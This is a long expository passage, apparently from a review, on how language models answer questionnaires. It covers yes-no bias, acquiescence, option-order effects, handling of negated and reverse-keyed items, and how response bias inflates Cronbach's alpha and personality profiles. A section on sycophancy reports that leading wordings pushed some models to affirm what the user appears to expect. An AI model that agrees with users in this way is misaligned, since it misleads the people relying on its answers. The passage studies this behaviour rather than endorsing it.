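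A model may lean towards "yes" or "no" because that word was more common in its training text. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), tested this idea on 16 models from four families. They used two sets of questions, each with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers. One set covers general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other describes a situation, such as Chao making Yan's job easier, and then asks a question about it, such as whether Chao is helping Yan.

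Without instructions or worked examples, all four model families leaned towards yes on the general-knowledge questions, but three of them leaned towards no on the situations. This suggests that word frequency isn't the main cause, because it should make a model prefer the same word on both sets.

Bhatt and Ivanova also tried two corrections. First, they measured how probable each model made "yes" and "no" without a preceding question, and subtracted that preference from its answers. This should remove a lean that comes from word frequency, but in three of four test conditions it produced an average bias in the opposite direction. The second correction subtracted the model's average lean on other questions from the same set and removed nearly all the bias. The lean therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and questions, so a researcher can't measure it once and apply the figure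 everywhere.

Newer models also split. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 questions about what follows from statements of probability. One question gives the premise that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether it is true that he might be there. The correct answer is yes. If "true" becomes "false", the correct answer becomes no. As with balanced keying, this separates the content from the tendency to give one answer:

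bias = accuracy where "yes" is correct − accuracy where "no" is correct

The scale runs from −1 for a model that always says no to +1 for one that always says yes. Of the 29 models, 15 leaned towards yes and 14 towards no. Scores ranged from −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model. Models in the same family could lean in opposite directions, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored −0.57. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34. The lean also depended on the content of the question. On questions that go from "probably" to "might", like the one about Savir, 28 of the 29 models leaned towards yes.

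Some of the lean towards "no" may come from the scoring. Knowing that Savir *might* attend doesn't tell us whether he probably will. A careful respondent could therefore answer "no" to "Is it false that he will probably attend?", but Hasan and colleagues counted that answer as an error. On the questions without negation, Opus 4.7 was right 89% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 87% when it was "no", so its lean nearly disappears. GPT-5.4-mini still favoured "no" on these questions, scoring 67% when the correct answer was "yes" and 89% when it was "no".

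Personality questionnaires show a similar split. Of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, some tended to agree with items regardless of content and others tended to disagree. Correcting any one model's scores on the assumption that language models generally lean towards yes, or towards no, is therefore unsafe.

### Separating word, position and agreement

Moral dilemmas gave another early sign of a "no" bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers with people's and found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while people did not. A model's advice could therefore change with the phrasing of the question even when the physical action stayed the same. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the bias also appeared in more naturalistic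 dilemmas.

A "yes" answer can result from a preference for the word itself, for its position on the page, or for the verdict it expresses. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these preferences by putting 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 1.35 million trials.

The method starts by asking a model whether it approves of an action and, in a separate chat, whether it opposes it. If it says no to both, something other than its view of the action is affecting the answers. Huang then repeats the questions with "no" printed before "yes". Let d(yes first) and d(no first) be the pull towards "yes" under the two orders, on a scale from −1 to +1. Then:

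word effect = [d(yes first) + d(no first)]/2

position effect = [d(yes first) − d(no first)]/2

With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first, close to the strongest possible pull towards "no". The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, which implies a weaker pull of −0.49 when "no" came first. The model therefore also favoured the option printed last.

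This still doesn't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirming, because "yes" always affirms what the question asks. Huang therefore replaced the words with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant yes and which came first. Any remaining preference is for affirming or denying itself. Sonnet 4.5 had almost none (+0.04), so its strong "no" bias came from the words and their positions.

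OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed the reverse. With little or no reasoning, its pull towards "yes" on the ordinary yes/no questions was only −0.08, which looks unbiased. With neutral labels, it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by +0.42, whether the question was about approving or opposing. This is acquiescence in the strict sense, which the yes/no test did not detect, possibly because a pull away from the word "yes" cancelled the pull towards affirming.

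Asking a model to reason before answering changed these effects but did not always remove them. Sonnet 4.5's bias on yes/no questions moved 0.70 closer to zero, while Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at its highest reasoning setting. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which effects it showed.

The effects were largest on dilemmas where a model had no strong preference between the two actions. Where it clearly favoured one, it answered consistently under both wordings. Messick described a similar tendency in people to agree with items they do not know how to answer. For the same reason, models might be especially likely to acquiesce on questionnaire items that hardly apply to them, such as "I like to go to parties", though Huang tested only moral dilemmas.

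The order of the options also affects answers on rating scales. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 13 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then reversed the order of the answer options. Each number kept its meaning, so a scale from "1: strongly disagree" to "5: strongly agree" now began with the 5. Even so, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B only 28% of the time on the racism one. Changing the punctuation at the end of the prompt had much less effect, and most models kept at least 75% of their answers.

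A preference for an option's position can look like acquiescence. A model that always picks the last option will seem to agree with every item if the scale ends with "strongly agree", and to disagree with every item if the order is reversed. Balanced keying can't distinguish this from a real tendency to agree, because in both cases the model gives the same answer to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, but comparing the two orders can. Huang cites several earlier works on sensitivity to the order and labels of options, including a 2024 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner.

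A preference for the word "no" matters little on a questionnaire with numbered options from disagreement to agreement, because the word isn't among the options. A preference for agreeing, for an option's position in the list or for a particular digit can still shift the score. A model that says "no" too often on yes/no questions may therefore agree too often with the items on a personality questionnaire.

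### Does sycophancy predict yea-saying?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with its user. A sycophantic model won't necessarily agree with questionnaire items, because an item such as "I worry about things" doesn't show what the user thinks. Huang makes this point about the preference for affirmative verdicts, noting that the prompts contained no opinion for the models to defer to.

Leading questions fall between the two cases, since they hint at the answer the user expects. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?". The two have the same literal meaning, but the second can sound like a request for confirmation. Switching to the second wording raised Sonnet 4.6's share of "yes" answers from 23.5% to 84.5%, and Opus 4.7's from 10.0% to 66.4%. Yet on the main set of questions, which left this wording out, Sonnet leaned only slightly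 towards yes and Opus leaned towards no. So a model can react strongly to a hint without generally leaning towards yes. The reaction might not be sycophancy, because a model could read the second question as "It is correct, isn't it?" and answer that honestly.

Comparisons of models before and after training give no clear support for a link either. If training on human feedback made models sycophantic, and sycophancy caused yea-saying, chat models should be more acquiescent than the base versions, which lack that training. Tjuatja and colleagues found that leading questions raised agreement by 11 points in the chat version of Llama 2 70B and by 7 points in the base version, but had no significant effect on the two smaller chat models. In the models that Bhatt and Ivanova tested, training to follow instructions reduced the average yes-no bias.

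None of these studies measured both sycophancy and questionnaire acquiescence in the same models, so it is still unknown whether one predicts the other. For now, evidence that a model agrees with its users can't replace measuring how it answers forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

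## Why do models give opposite statements the same answer?

A language model that agrees both that it is extraverted and that it is introverted may be yea-saying, which means agreeing with statements regardless of their content. It may also have failed to treat the second statement as a reversal of the first, or the two statements may not be true opposites. Each explanation has some support, and how much varies by model. The cause matters for claims that models describe themselves flatteringly, because balanced keying corrects for yea-saying but can hide a flattering self-description in a model that misses reversals.

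### Agreement with both sides

The agree-bias figures quoted earlier come from Sühr and colleagues, who posted the first clear demonstration of the problem in 2023 and published it in 2025. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without assigning a persona. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed an agree bias of 1.5, which fewer than one in 200 people in the human comparison sample reached. GPT-4's bias of 0.6 was not statistically unusual, since about one person in nine agreed with opposite statements at least as much.

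In a second test, the researchers checked whether answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items move in opposite directions. The models gave almost the same answers each time they took the questionnaire, so to get answers that varied, the researchers had each model answer the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 as 100 different personas, such as a vegan who does yoga daily and works in marketing. They then looked for the main dimensions along which the answers varied together. An item's loading on a dimension is its correlation with that dimension. On an extraversion dimension, items about being outgoing should have positive loadings and items about being reserved should have negative ones.

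Human answers show this pattern clearly. GPT-4's answers showed it to a limited extent, and those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not. When the researchers removed the personas, fixed the first answer and let the model give the other 59, GPT-4 separated the two kinds of item even less.

The persona results are weaker evidence than the agree-bias figures about how models describe themselves, because a model might fail to portray 100 people coherently and still answer consistently for itself. But the persona results do show that a common quality check can miss the problem. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 for the three models. Researchers normally accept values in that range, but the models' answers did not fit the five-trait structure that the questionnaire is meant to measure.

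### People contradict themselves too

Human respondents also give opposite statements the same answer. *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items* (2008) found that respondents answered opposite items on the same side of the neutral point about 20% of the time on average. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024), a brief on questionnaire design, cites studies that flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering opposite items too similarly.

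Even a small share of careless respondents can distort a scale. Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors defined by negatively keyed items*, simulated respondents who overlook reversals. When 10% of the sample answered this way, the reverse-keyed items appeared to measure a separate trait.

Elek and colleagues' review lists other causes besides carelessness. A respondent may not regard the word in the reversed item as the opposite of the word in the forward one, or can find a negated statement hard to process. For example, someone reading "I do not like being center of attention" might decide that they do like it, lose track of the "not", and tick "agree".

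In *Misresponse to survey questions*, Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters also distinguish misresponse to a negated item from misresponse to an item built on an opposite idea. "I am not talkative" is negated, whereas "I am quiet" uses an opposite word. A respondent could answer one correctly and the other incorrectly.

Despite these problems, Weijters and Baumgartner (2012), in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, recommend keeping reversed items, with caution. These items help control acquiescence, interrupt automatic answering and cover more of the trait.

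Some questionnaires have a built-in check for contradictory answers. The MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, has an inconsistency scale, and a score above 80 traditionally invalidates a person's results. *MindShift* (2025) gave the MMPI to language models and found that some of them scored above 80 and produced untrustworthy profiles.

A model that receives each item in a fresh chat can't get tired or bored over a long questionnaire, so the explanation that people answer carelessly doesn't directly apply to it. The model could still have trouble with negation or opposite words.

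### Four statements that separate the explanations

A single pair of items can't distinguish between the possible causes, but four related statements can. Elek and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kam and colleagues that used this design for physical height, with the statements "I am tall", "I am not tall", "I am short" and "I am not short". Applied to talkativeness, clear cases would look like this:

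| Respondent | "I am talkative" | "I am not talkative" | "I am quiet" | "I am not quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative and consistent | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Yes-sayer | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Talkative, but misses "not" | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Talkative, but misses that "quiet" is an opposite | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Neither talkative nor quiet | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |

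Agreement with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" could come from a yes-sayer or from someone who misses that "quiet" is the opposite of "talkative". A yes-sayer could also agree with both "I am talkative" and "I am not talkative", as could someone who misses the "not". Adding a fourth statement, "I am not quiet", makes it possible to tell these three kinds of respondent apart, because each would give a different set of answers to the four statements.

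Rating scales can also help distinguish yea-saying from missed reversals. Yea-saying raises every answer, whereas a respondent who misses a reversal answers the reverse-keyed item as if it were forward-keyed. A respondent with a trait level of 4 would then answer 4 to both items, which looks like yea-saying, while one with a trait level of 2 would answer 2 to both, which looks like nay-saying. A model that described itself as kind and calm but missed every reversal would therefore look like a yea-sayer on agreeableness and a nay-sayer on neuroticism.

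Missed reversals can also make a flattering self-description look like yea-saying. Suppose a model would answer 4 to "I treat people kindly" and 2 to "I am often rude to people", but misses the reversal in the second statement and answers 4 to both. The formulas for balanced keying then give a trait estimate of 3 and a bias estimate of 1, the same as for a respondent who agrees with everything. A researcher would wrongly attribute the high score on kindness to yea-saying. In this case, the forward-keyed items alone would have given the better estimate.

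### Do models miss the "not"?

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested both kinds of reversal. They collected 693 statements from 39 questionnaires on personality, values and beliefs, and removed any negations already in them. They then wrote two reversed versions of each. One of the originals, for example, was "Poor people often lack a competitive drive to get ahead":

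- **Direct negation:** "Poor people do not lack a competitive drive to get ahead."
- **Reversal by rewording:** "Poor people have a competitive drive to get ahead."

The researchers asked 15 models whether they agreed with each version, yes or no. Negation consistency is the share of statements on which a model changed its answer when the meaning was reversed. Random answers score about 0.5, and a model that always says yes scores 0.

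Ten of the 15 models scored close to 0.5 or lower. The five that did better on both kinds of reversal were FLAN-T5-Large, FLAN-T5-XL, BLOOMZ-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of the weaker models, BLOOMZ-1B1, usually kept its answer when the options changed from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", but it also gave the same answer when the statement was negated. This looks more like giving one answer to everything than confusion about negation.

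All 15 models were less consistent on the reworded statements than on the directly negated ones, so overlooking the word "not" can't fully explain the inconsistency. Shu and colleagues suggest that "not" can prompt a model to change its answer, while a reworded statement requires a better grasp of its meaning.

But some of the apparent failures may be reasonable answers. Someone who thinks poor people differ from one another as much as anyone else could reject all three statements about competitive drive. The consistency score doesn't show whether a model said yes to both versions or no to both, so it can't be used to distinguish such a respondent from a yes-sayer.

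Across ten models, personas lowered negation consistency on average, whether the prompt said only "You are a normal person" or listed 35 characteristics. Sühr and colleagues used personas, so their results may overstate how inconsistent the same models are without one.

The models in that test are old, and apart from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 none had more than 13 billion parameters, but newer ones also have trouble with negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), base models including Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 were 89% to 97% accurate on positive prompts but only 53% to 64% accurate on negated ones. But these models scored above 95% on a measure of whether the negation affected them at all. The "not" seems to affect their output, but too weakly to change the answer. If this carries over to rating scales, a model might give a negated item a 3 where a 2 would be consistent, rather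 than ignoring the negation completely.

Negating a question can also change which answer a model favours. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared models' judgments of stories across languages. Models leaned towards "no" on plain questions in every combination of model and language, but negative questions reversed the measured lean in 19 of 48 combinations. Part of this may come from the ambiguity of "yes" after a negative question, as with the leading questions described earlier.

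Text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, have a related problem with opposite words. According to *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for analysing questionnaires from their wording alone, embeddings do not represent reverse-keyed items as opposites. Software that compares embeddings therefore misses the negative correlations in human answers. A chat model does much more than compare embeddings, so this only hints at why it might give "I am quiet" the same answer as "I am talkative".

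Meyer and colleagues tested whether negation explained the positive forward-reverse correlations across their 56 models. When they dropped the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation, the correlations for the five traits changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. They also point to the Barratt scale, an impulsiveness questionnaire in which only one of 30 items contains an explicit negation. Difficulty with negation therefore does not explain why the models differed from people.

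This check doesn't rule out that models fail to treat opposite words as opposites. If a model answered "I keep my cool" as though it were another statement about worrying, removing items with "not" would make no difference. Two other findings make a general tendency to agree or disagree a more likely explanation, at least for the differences between models. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item, whereas a model that only missed reversals would still answer items about kindness differently from items about worry. Meyer and colleagues also report that a model's bias tends to keep its direction and size across scales, especially within one questionnaire. If the models described themselves as agreeable and calm but missed reversals, the direction of the bias should change between agreeableness and neuroticism.

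### Statements that can both be false

Some models have good reason to reject two opposite statements. Elek and colleagues call pairs such as "tall" and "short" "contraries", because both can be false, and pairs such as "alive" and "dead" "contradictions", because exactly one must be true. A person of average height is neither tall nor short, and a model with no social life could likewise deny both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" without error. Because many questionnaire items presuppose a human life, this may be much more common for models than for people.

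Such a model's score depends on how the reversed item is worded, and is not useful evidence about the model either way. If the questionnaire pairs "I am talkative" with "I am quiet", the model denies both and looks like a nay-sayer. If it pairs "I am talkative" with "I am not talkative", the model denies the first, accepts the second and scores as a consistent introvert.

Two opposite descriptions are contraries if both can be false. A respondent who is neither extraverted nor introverted should deny both, but Sühr and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 agreed too much with both kinds of item. Contraries could explain some of the nay-saying models in the study by Meyer and colleagues, as could a reluctance to claim inner experience.

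Agreeing with both statements can also be reasonable when they are compatible, as with worrying a lot and still keeping one's cool. Leonard Rorer had argued by 1965 that inconsistent answers to oppositely keyed items don't establish a response style if the statements don't logically exclude each other.

Even adding "not" to an item may not exactly reverse its meaning. Elek and colleagues describe research finding that people often take "I am not big" to mean "I am small", but are less likely to take "I am not small" to mean "I am big". A negated item can therefore describe the opposite end of a trait or only the middle, depending on the adjective.

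Such effects can make a questionnaire appear to measure two traits instead of one. In the study of height, very tall and very short people fit a single dimension well, but people of average height did not. The personas used by Sühr and colleagues might have caused a similar problem. A few facts about diet, hobbies and work leave most personality traits unspecified, so many of the simulated people may have been neither outgoing nor reserved. But average people are also common in human samples, where forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items still load in opposite directions. Contraries are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

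### Agreement that comes only from reversed items

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), an audit from October 2026, shows that models can reach similar levels of agreement in very different ways. It used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees had answered 68 items about their performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. Thirteen items were reverse-keyed, including "I usually resist new ideas". The models received the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and position, and answered in the role of each employee. The results therefore concern simulation, but a model must handle reversed statements correctly in a simulation too.

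Forty-seven of the models wrote their answers as text. The other 14 were "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on the scale. By default, the researchers turned these probabilities into one answer by rounding the average rating.

They measured agreement in two ways. The first, the balanced acquiescence index, works like the bias estimate described earlier, but is relative to the human value and expressed in standard deviations of the index among people. They also reported the forward and reverse differences separately to show where any extra agreement comes from. The second measure, the keying gap, is the forward average minus the reverse average. It is zero for a respondent who agrees equally with everything, and large for one who accepts the forward-keyed items and rejects the reverse-keyed ones.

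| Respondents | Extra agreement, forward-keyed | Extra agreement, reverse-keyed | Acquiescence index | Keying gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Jev 1.13 | +1.10 | +0.92 | +1.01 | 1.72 |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 | +3.54 | 1.05 |
| Decider v1 27B | +0.18 | +1.99 | +1.08 | 1.31 |
| Kev 4B | +0.18 | +2.95 | +1.57 | 0.96 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 | +2.68 | 0.21 |
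| Median of the 47 text models | −1.20 | +1.40 | +0.21 | 1.20 |

Jev and Decider v1 have almost the same acquiescence index, but for different reasons. Jev agreed more than people did with both kinds of item, as a yes-sayer would. Decider v1 agreed with forward-keyed items about as much as people did, and nearly all its extra agreement came from reverse-keyed ones. Kev 4B, Decider v1.1, Drex v1.5 and Microsoft-Decision-1 showed the same pattern as Decider v1. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė take this as a sign that these models mishandle reversed statements rather than say yes to everything.

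Microsoft-Decision-1 is the most extreme case. It was the only model in the comparison whose answers to reverse-keyed items were closer to people's recoded answers than to their original ones, as if the statements had been worded positively. On "I usually resist new ideas", people averaged 1.86 and the model 3.86. That statement contains no negation, at least in English, so the model would have misunderstood "resist" rather than missed a "not".

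For the other models, the pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because yea-saying combined with a pull towards the middle of the scale would also produce it. Most people in the survey agreed with the forward-keyed items and disagreed with the reverse-keyed ones, so a pull towards the middle would lower the forward average and raise the reverse average. If it moved each by 1 unit and yea-saying raised both by 1, the net change would be 0 on forward-keyed items and +2 on reverse-keyed ones, almost exactly the figures for Decider v1. That model did choose the midpoint more often than people (34% of answers against 21%), and it almost never chose an endpoint.

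The researchers averaged over each model's answer probabilities to get a single answer, which may have added to this. When the probabilities are widely spread, the average lies near the middle of the scale, and 12 of the 14 decision models were less certain about reverse-keyed items than about forward-keyed ones. Uncertainty alone could then make a model appear to disagree too little with reversed statements. It can't explain the result for Microsoft-Decision-1, because that model was about equally certain on both kinds of item and its average of 3.86 is well on the agreeing side.

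The text models show little tendency to agree with items regardless of content. They typically agreed less than people with forward-keyed items and more than people with reverse-keyed ones, so the two differences largely cancel in the acquiescence index. A pull towards the middle of the scale would produce this pattern without much yea-saying. The models' answers do reflect the reversals. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an earlier audit by the same researchers, found that answers to the two kinds of item were negatively correlated in all 31 models tested for this, with an average correlation of −0.52.

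### A reversal missed in the scoring

Contradictory answers can also come from the researcher's data processing. In the published version of the earlier audit, the human answers to reverse-keyed items were already recoded, but the models' answers were not. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.97 on "I usually resist new ideas", close to the human average of 1.86, but the scoring compared it with the recoded human average of 4.14 and counted an error of more than two points.

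Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė corrected this in the October audit. Their overall measure is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a simulated sample resembles the human one. The correction raised the score for all 36 text models they rescored, by a median of 0.093. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose only from 0.714 to 0.743, so it fell from first place to tenth, and MiniMax M3 took the lead with 0.813. The main conclusion, that the models can't simply replace human respondents, did not change.

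The earlier finding on acquiescence did change. The first audit had measured acquiescence by the keying gap, although a large gap means a respondent distinguishes between the two kinds of item. Recoding had removed most of the gap from the human data but not from the models' data, so a model that handled reversals correctly looked acquiescent. GPT-5.4-mini's reported excess fell from 1.29 human standard deviations to 0.21 with the balanced index and matching data.

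Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė now recommend checking the direction of the reverse-keyed items on both sides of every comparison. One item with a predictable answer, such as the one about resisting new ideas, is enough to reveal a mismatch.

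## How much of the difference between models is response bias?

On a standard personality questionnaire, most of the systematic difference between language models comes from a general tendency to agree or disagree. Meyer and colleagues put the share at 81% to 90% for models, compared with 9% to 16% for people. These figures measure differences between models, not the strength of the bias in any one model.

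### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 models as one respondent. Of these, 46 had downloadable weights and 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were commercial models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, so each model gave its most probable answer to every item.

The models answered 29 instruments, counting each scale or task that measures one trait as a separate instrument. Five are the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO-300, which 20,993 people also answered. The other 24 come from a study of risk preference with 1,507 people. They include questionnaires on impulsivity and risk taking, and tasks in which respondents choose between gambles.

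For the Big Five, the main evidence is the forward-reverse correlation, where a positive value means that respondents differ mainly in directional bias.

| Trait | All 56 models | Without five constant responders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
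| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The formula derived earlier, (1 + r)/2, turns these correlations into the bias shares of 81% to 90% and 9% to 16%.

The middle column leaves out the five models that gave the same number to every item, to check whether a few extreme cases produced the result. Without them, the bias share falls by 3 to 5 percentage points per trait, to about 78% to 87%. Bias still dominates, but the estimates are imprecise. For agreeableness, the 95% confidence interval of the correlation runs from +0.32 to +0.72, which corresponds to a bias share between 66% and 86%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the models were independent, and the panel often includes several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

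### Larger and commercial models

Among the 46 downloadable models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 in magnitude to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest decline.

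Meyer and colleagues queried the ten commercial models in April and May 2026. These models were less biased than the downloadable ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their forward-reverse correlations were weaker but still positive, though ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

Whether these commercial models are more biased than people depends on the comparison. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the human answers, and by that standard the models were more biased throughout. Averaging removes noise from individual answers, but it also lets yea-sayers and nay-sayers cancel out, which makes people look less biased than most individuals are. The fair answer probably lies between the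 two comparisons.

### How a high alpha can measure bias alone

Before researchers add up the items of a scale, they usually calculate Cronbach's alpha to check that the answers move together. For a scale with k items, it is:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

When items rise and fall together, the totals vary far more than the separate items do, and Cronbach's alpha approaches 1. Both a shared trait and a shared habit of agreeing have this effect.

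Suppose three models rate four statements about kindness without regard to what the statements mean. Model A usually answers 2, model B usually answers 3 and model C usually answers 4:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total if all items are forward-keyed | Total if items 3 and 4 are reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 11 |
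| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 13 |

The four item variances add up to 5. If all the items are forward-keyed, the totals have a variance of 16, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 5/16) = 0.92. Researchers would normally call that excellent and conclude that model C is much kinder than model A.

Now suppose items 3 and 4 describe unkindness and the models give the same answers. Recoding leaves the item variances unchanged, but the variance of the totals drops to 1.33 and alpha becomes −3.67. A negative alpha means that, after recoding, the average covariance between items is negative. Alpha fell because the wording of the scale changed while the models' response habits stayed the same.

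The real results follow this pattern. On instruments with no or almost no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between two items was 0.61 across models, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with internal consistency in models and at −0.41 in people.

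The measurement model of Meyer and colleagues shows why consistency falls. If a share p of a long scale's items is reverse-keyed, the average correlation between recoded items is approximately:

[V(θ) + (1 − 2p)² V(b)] / [V(θ) + V(b) + V(noise)]

As before, V(θ) is the variance of the trait across respondents and V(b) is the variance of the bias. When no items are reverse-keyed, bias adds to consistency just as much as the trait does. On a balanced scale, where half the items are reverse-keyed, the bias term disappears and only the trait makes answers consistent. People's answers stay fairly consistent on balanced scales because people differ a lot in the trait.

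Meyer and colleagues repeated this analysis under ten prompting conditions, including the changes of context, answer method and option order described earlier. In two conditions, the prompt included the real answer histories of the 1,507 people before each item. The correlation between reverse keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. It also differed by no more than 0.09 between models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. The commercial models were tested only in the standard condition, so these checks don't cover them.

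An alpha of 0.9 on a scale whose items are all keyed in the same direction shows that models differ systematically in their answers, but not that they differ in the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. A high alpha is therefore not enough reason to trust a model's score, though it is often cited as one.

### Profiles that change with the items

Fourteen of the instruments had enough forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for Meyer and colleagues to score each model twice, once from each set. Under their measurement model, the gap between the two scores is twice the bias.

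When a model scores differently on forward- and reverse-keyed items, the choice of items can make it look better or worse. Suppose a model has a trait level of 3 on both conscientiousness and neuroticism and adds 0.6 points to every answer. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed conscientiousness items and only reverse-keyed neuroticism items would give it scores of 3.6 and 2.4, making it seem diligent and calm. The opposite selection would give it 2.4 and 3.6, making it seem careless and anxious.

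Meyer and colleagues summarise each profile's instability as an average bias across the 14 instruments. This bias was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for the commercial models and 0.48 for the downloadable ones. Individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. The human figure again comes from averaged answers, so it is lower than a typical individual's would be.

Models' profiles were less stable on the risk instruments, where the average bias was 0.51, than on the personality instruments, where it was 0.30. One of the gambling tasks may inflate the risk figure, because the position of its risky option depends on whether the gamble involves gains or losses. A respondent who avoids risk with gains but accepts it with losses, as people often do, would seem to prefer one position on the page.

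### A large share of small differences

The bias share is V(b) divided by V(θ) + V(b). It can be high because bias varies a lot between models, or because the trait varies very little.

For example, suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.2 points in both people and models. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.6 among people, bias accounts for 0.04/(0.36 + 0.04), or 10%, of the variance in their scores. If the trait has a standard deviation of only 0.1 among models, bias accounts for 0.04/(0.01 + 0.04), or 80%. Bias accounts for a larger share among models only because they differ less in the trait.

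Both reasons seem to apply. The downloadable models had larger biases than people, and their trait estimates varied less. For the commercial models, small trait differences probably matter more. Their biases on agreeableness and conscientiousness were about as large as the median person's, yet their forward-reverse correlations were still positive. Trait differences could be small if developers train their models to be similarly polite and careful. Bias can therefore account for a high share of the differences between models even when their self-descriptions are nearly correct.

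The share also leaves out any bias towards flattering answers that all models have in common, because a common bias changes only the average trait estimate. Meyer and colleagues describe the models' trait estimates as clustering near the midpoint of the scale, but this doesn't rule out a strong bias of this kind. Constant answers and automatic agreement both pull balanced scores towards the midpoint, so they could hide it.

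### Reliable scores from assigned personas

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about personality tests. They gave 18 models the same 300-item questionnaire and the shorter Big Five Inventory. On the longer one, alpha ranged from 0.95 to 0.97 for GPT-4o and from 0.95 to 0.98 for Google's Flan-PaLM 540B. For both models, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. The 2025 journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits this conclusion to some models under specific prompting configurations.

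Yea-saying can't explain these alphas. The scales are nearly balanced, so the factor (1 − 2p)² is at most 0.04 and bias adds almost nothing to alpha. The length of the scales partly explains the high values, because alpha rises with the number of items. With 60 items per trait, an alpha of 0.95 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.24. That is still well above the near-zero values that Meyer and colleagues found on balanced instruments.

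The two results differ because the studies used different kinds of respondent. Meyer and colleagues counted each model, answering with no assigned persona, as a respondent, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues gave the same model 1,250 prompts and counted each prompt as one. They made the prompts by combining 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. They explain that they could not calculate reliability without this variation.

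Some of the self-descriptions nearly state a trait. One character is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family, while another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out. A high alpha then shows that a model playing a shy character answers the extraversion items consistently. This is evidence that the model can simulate a character, but little evidence of how it describes itself when it isn't playing one.

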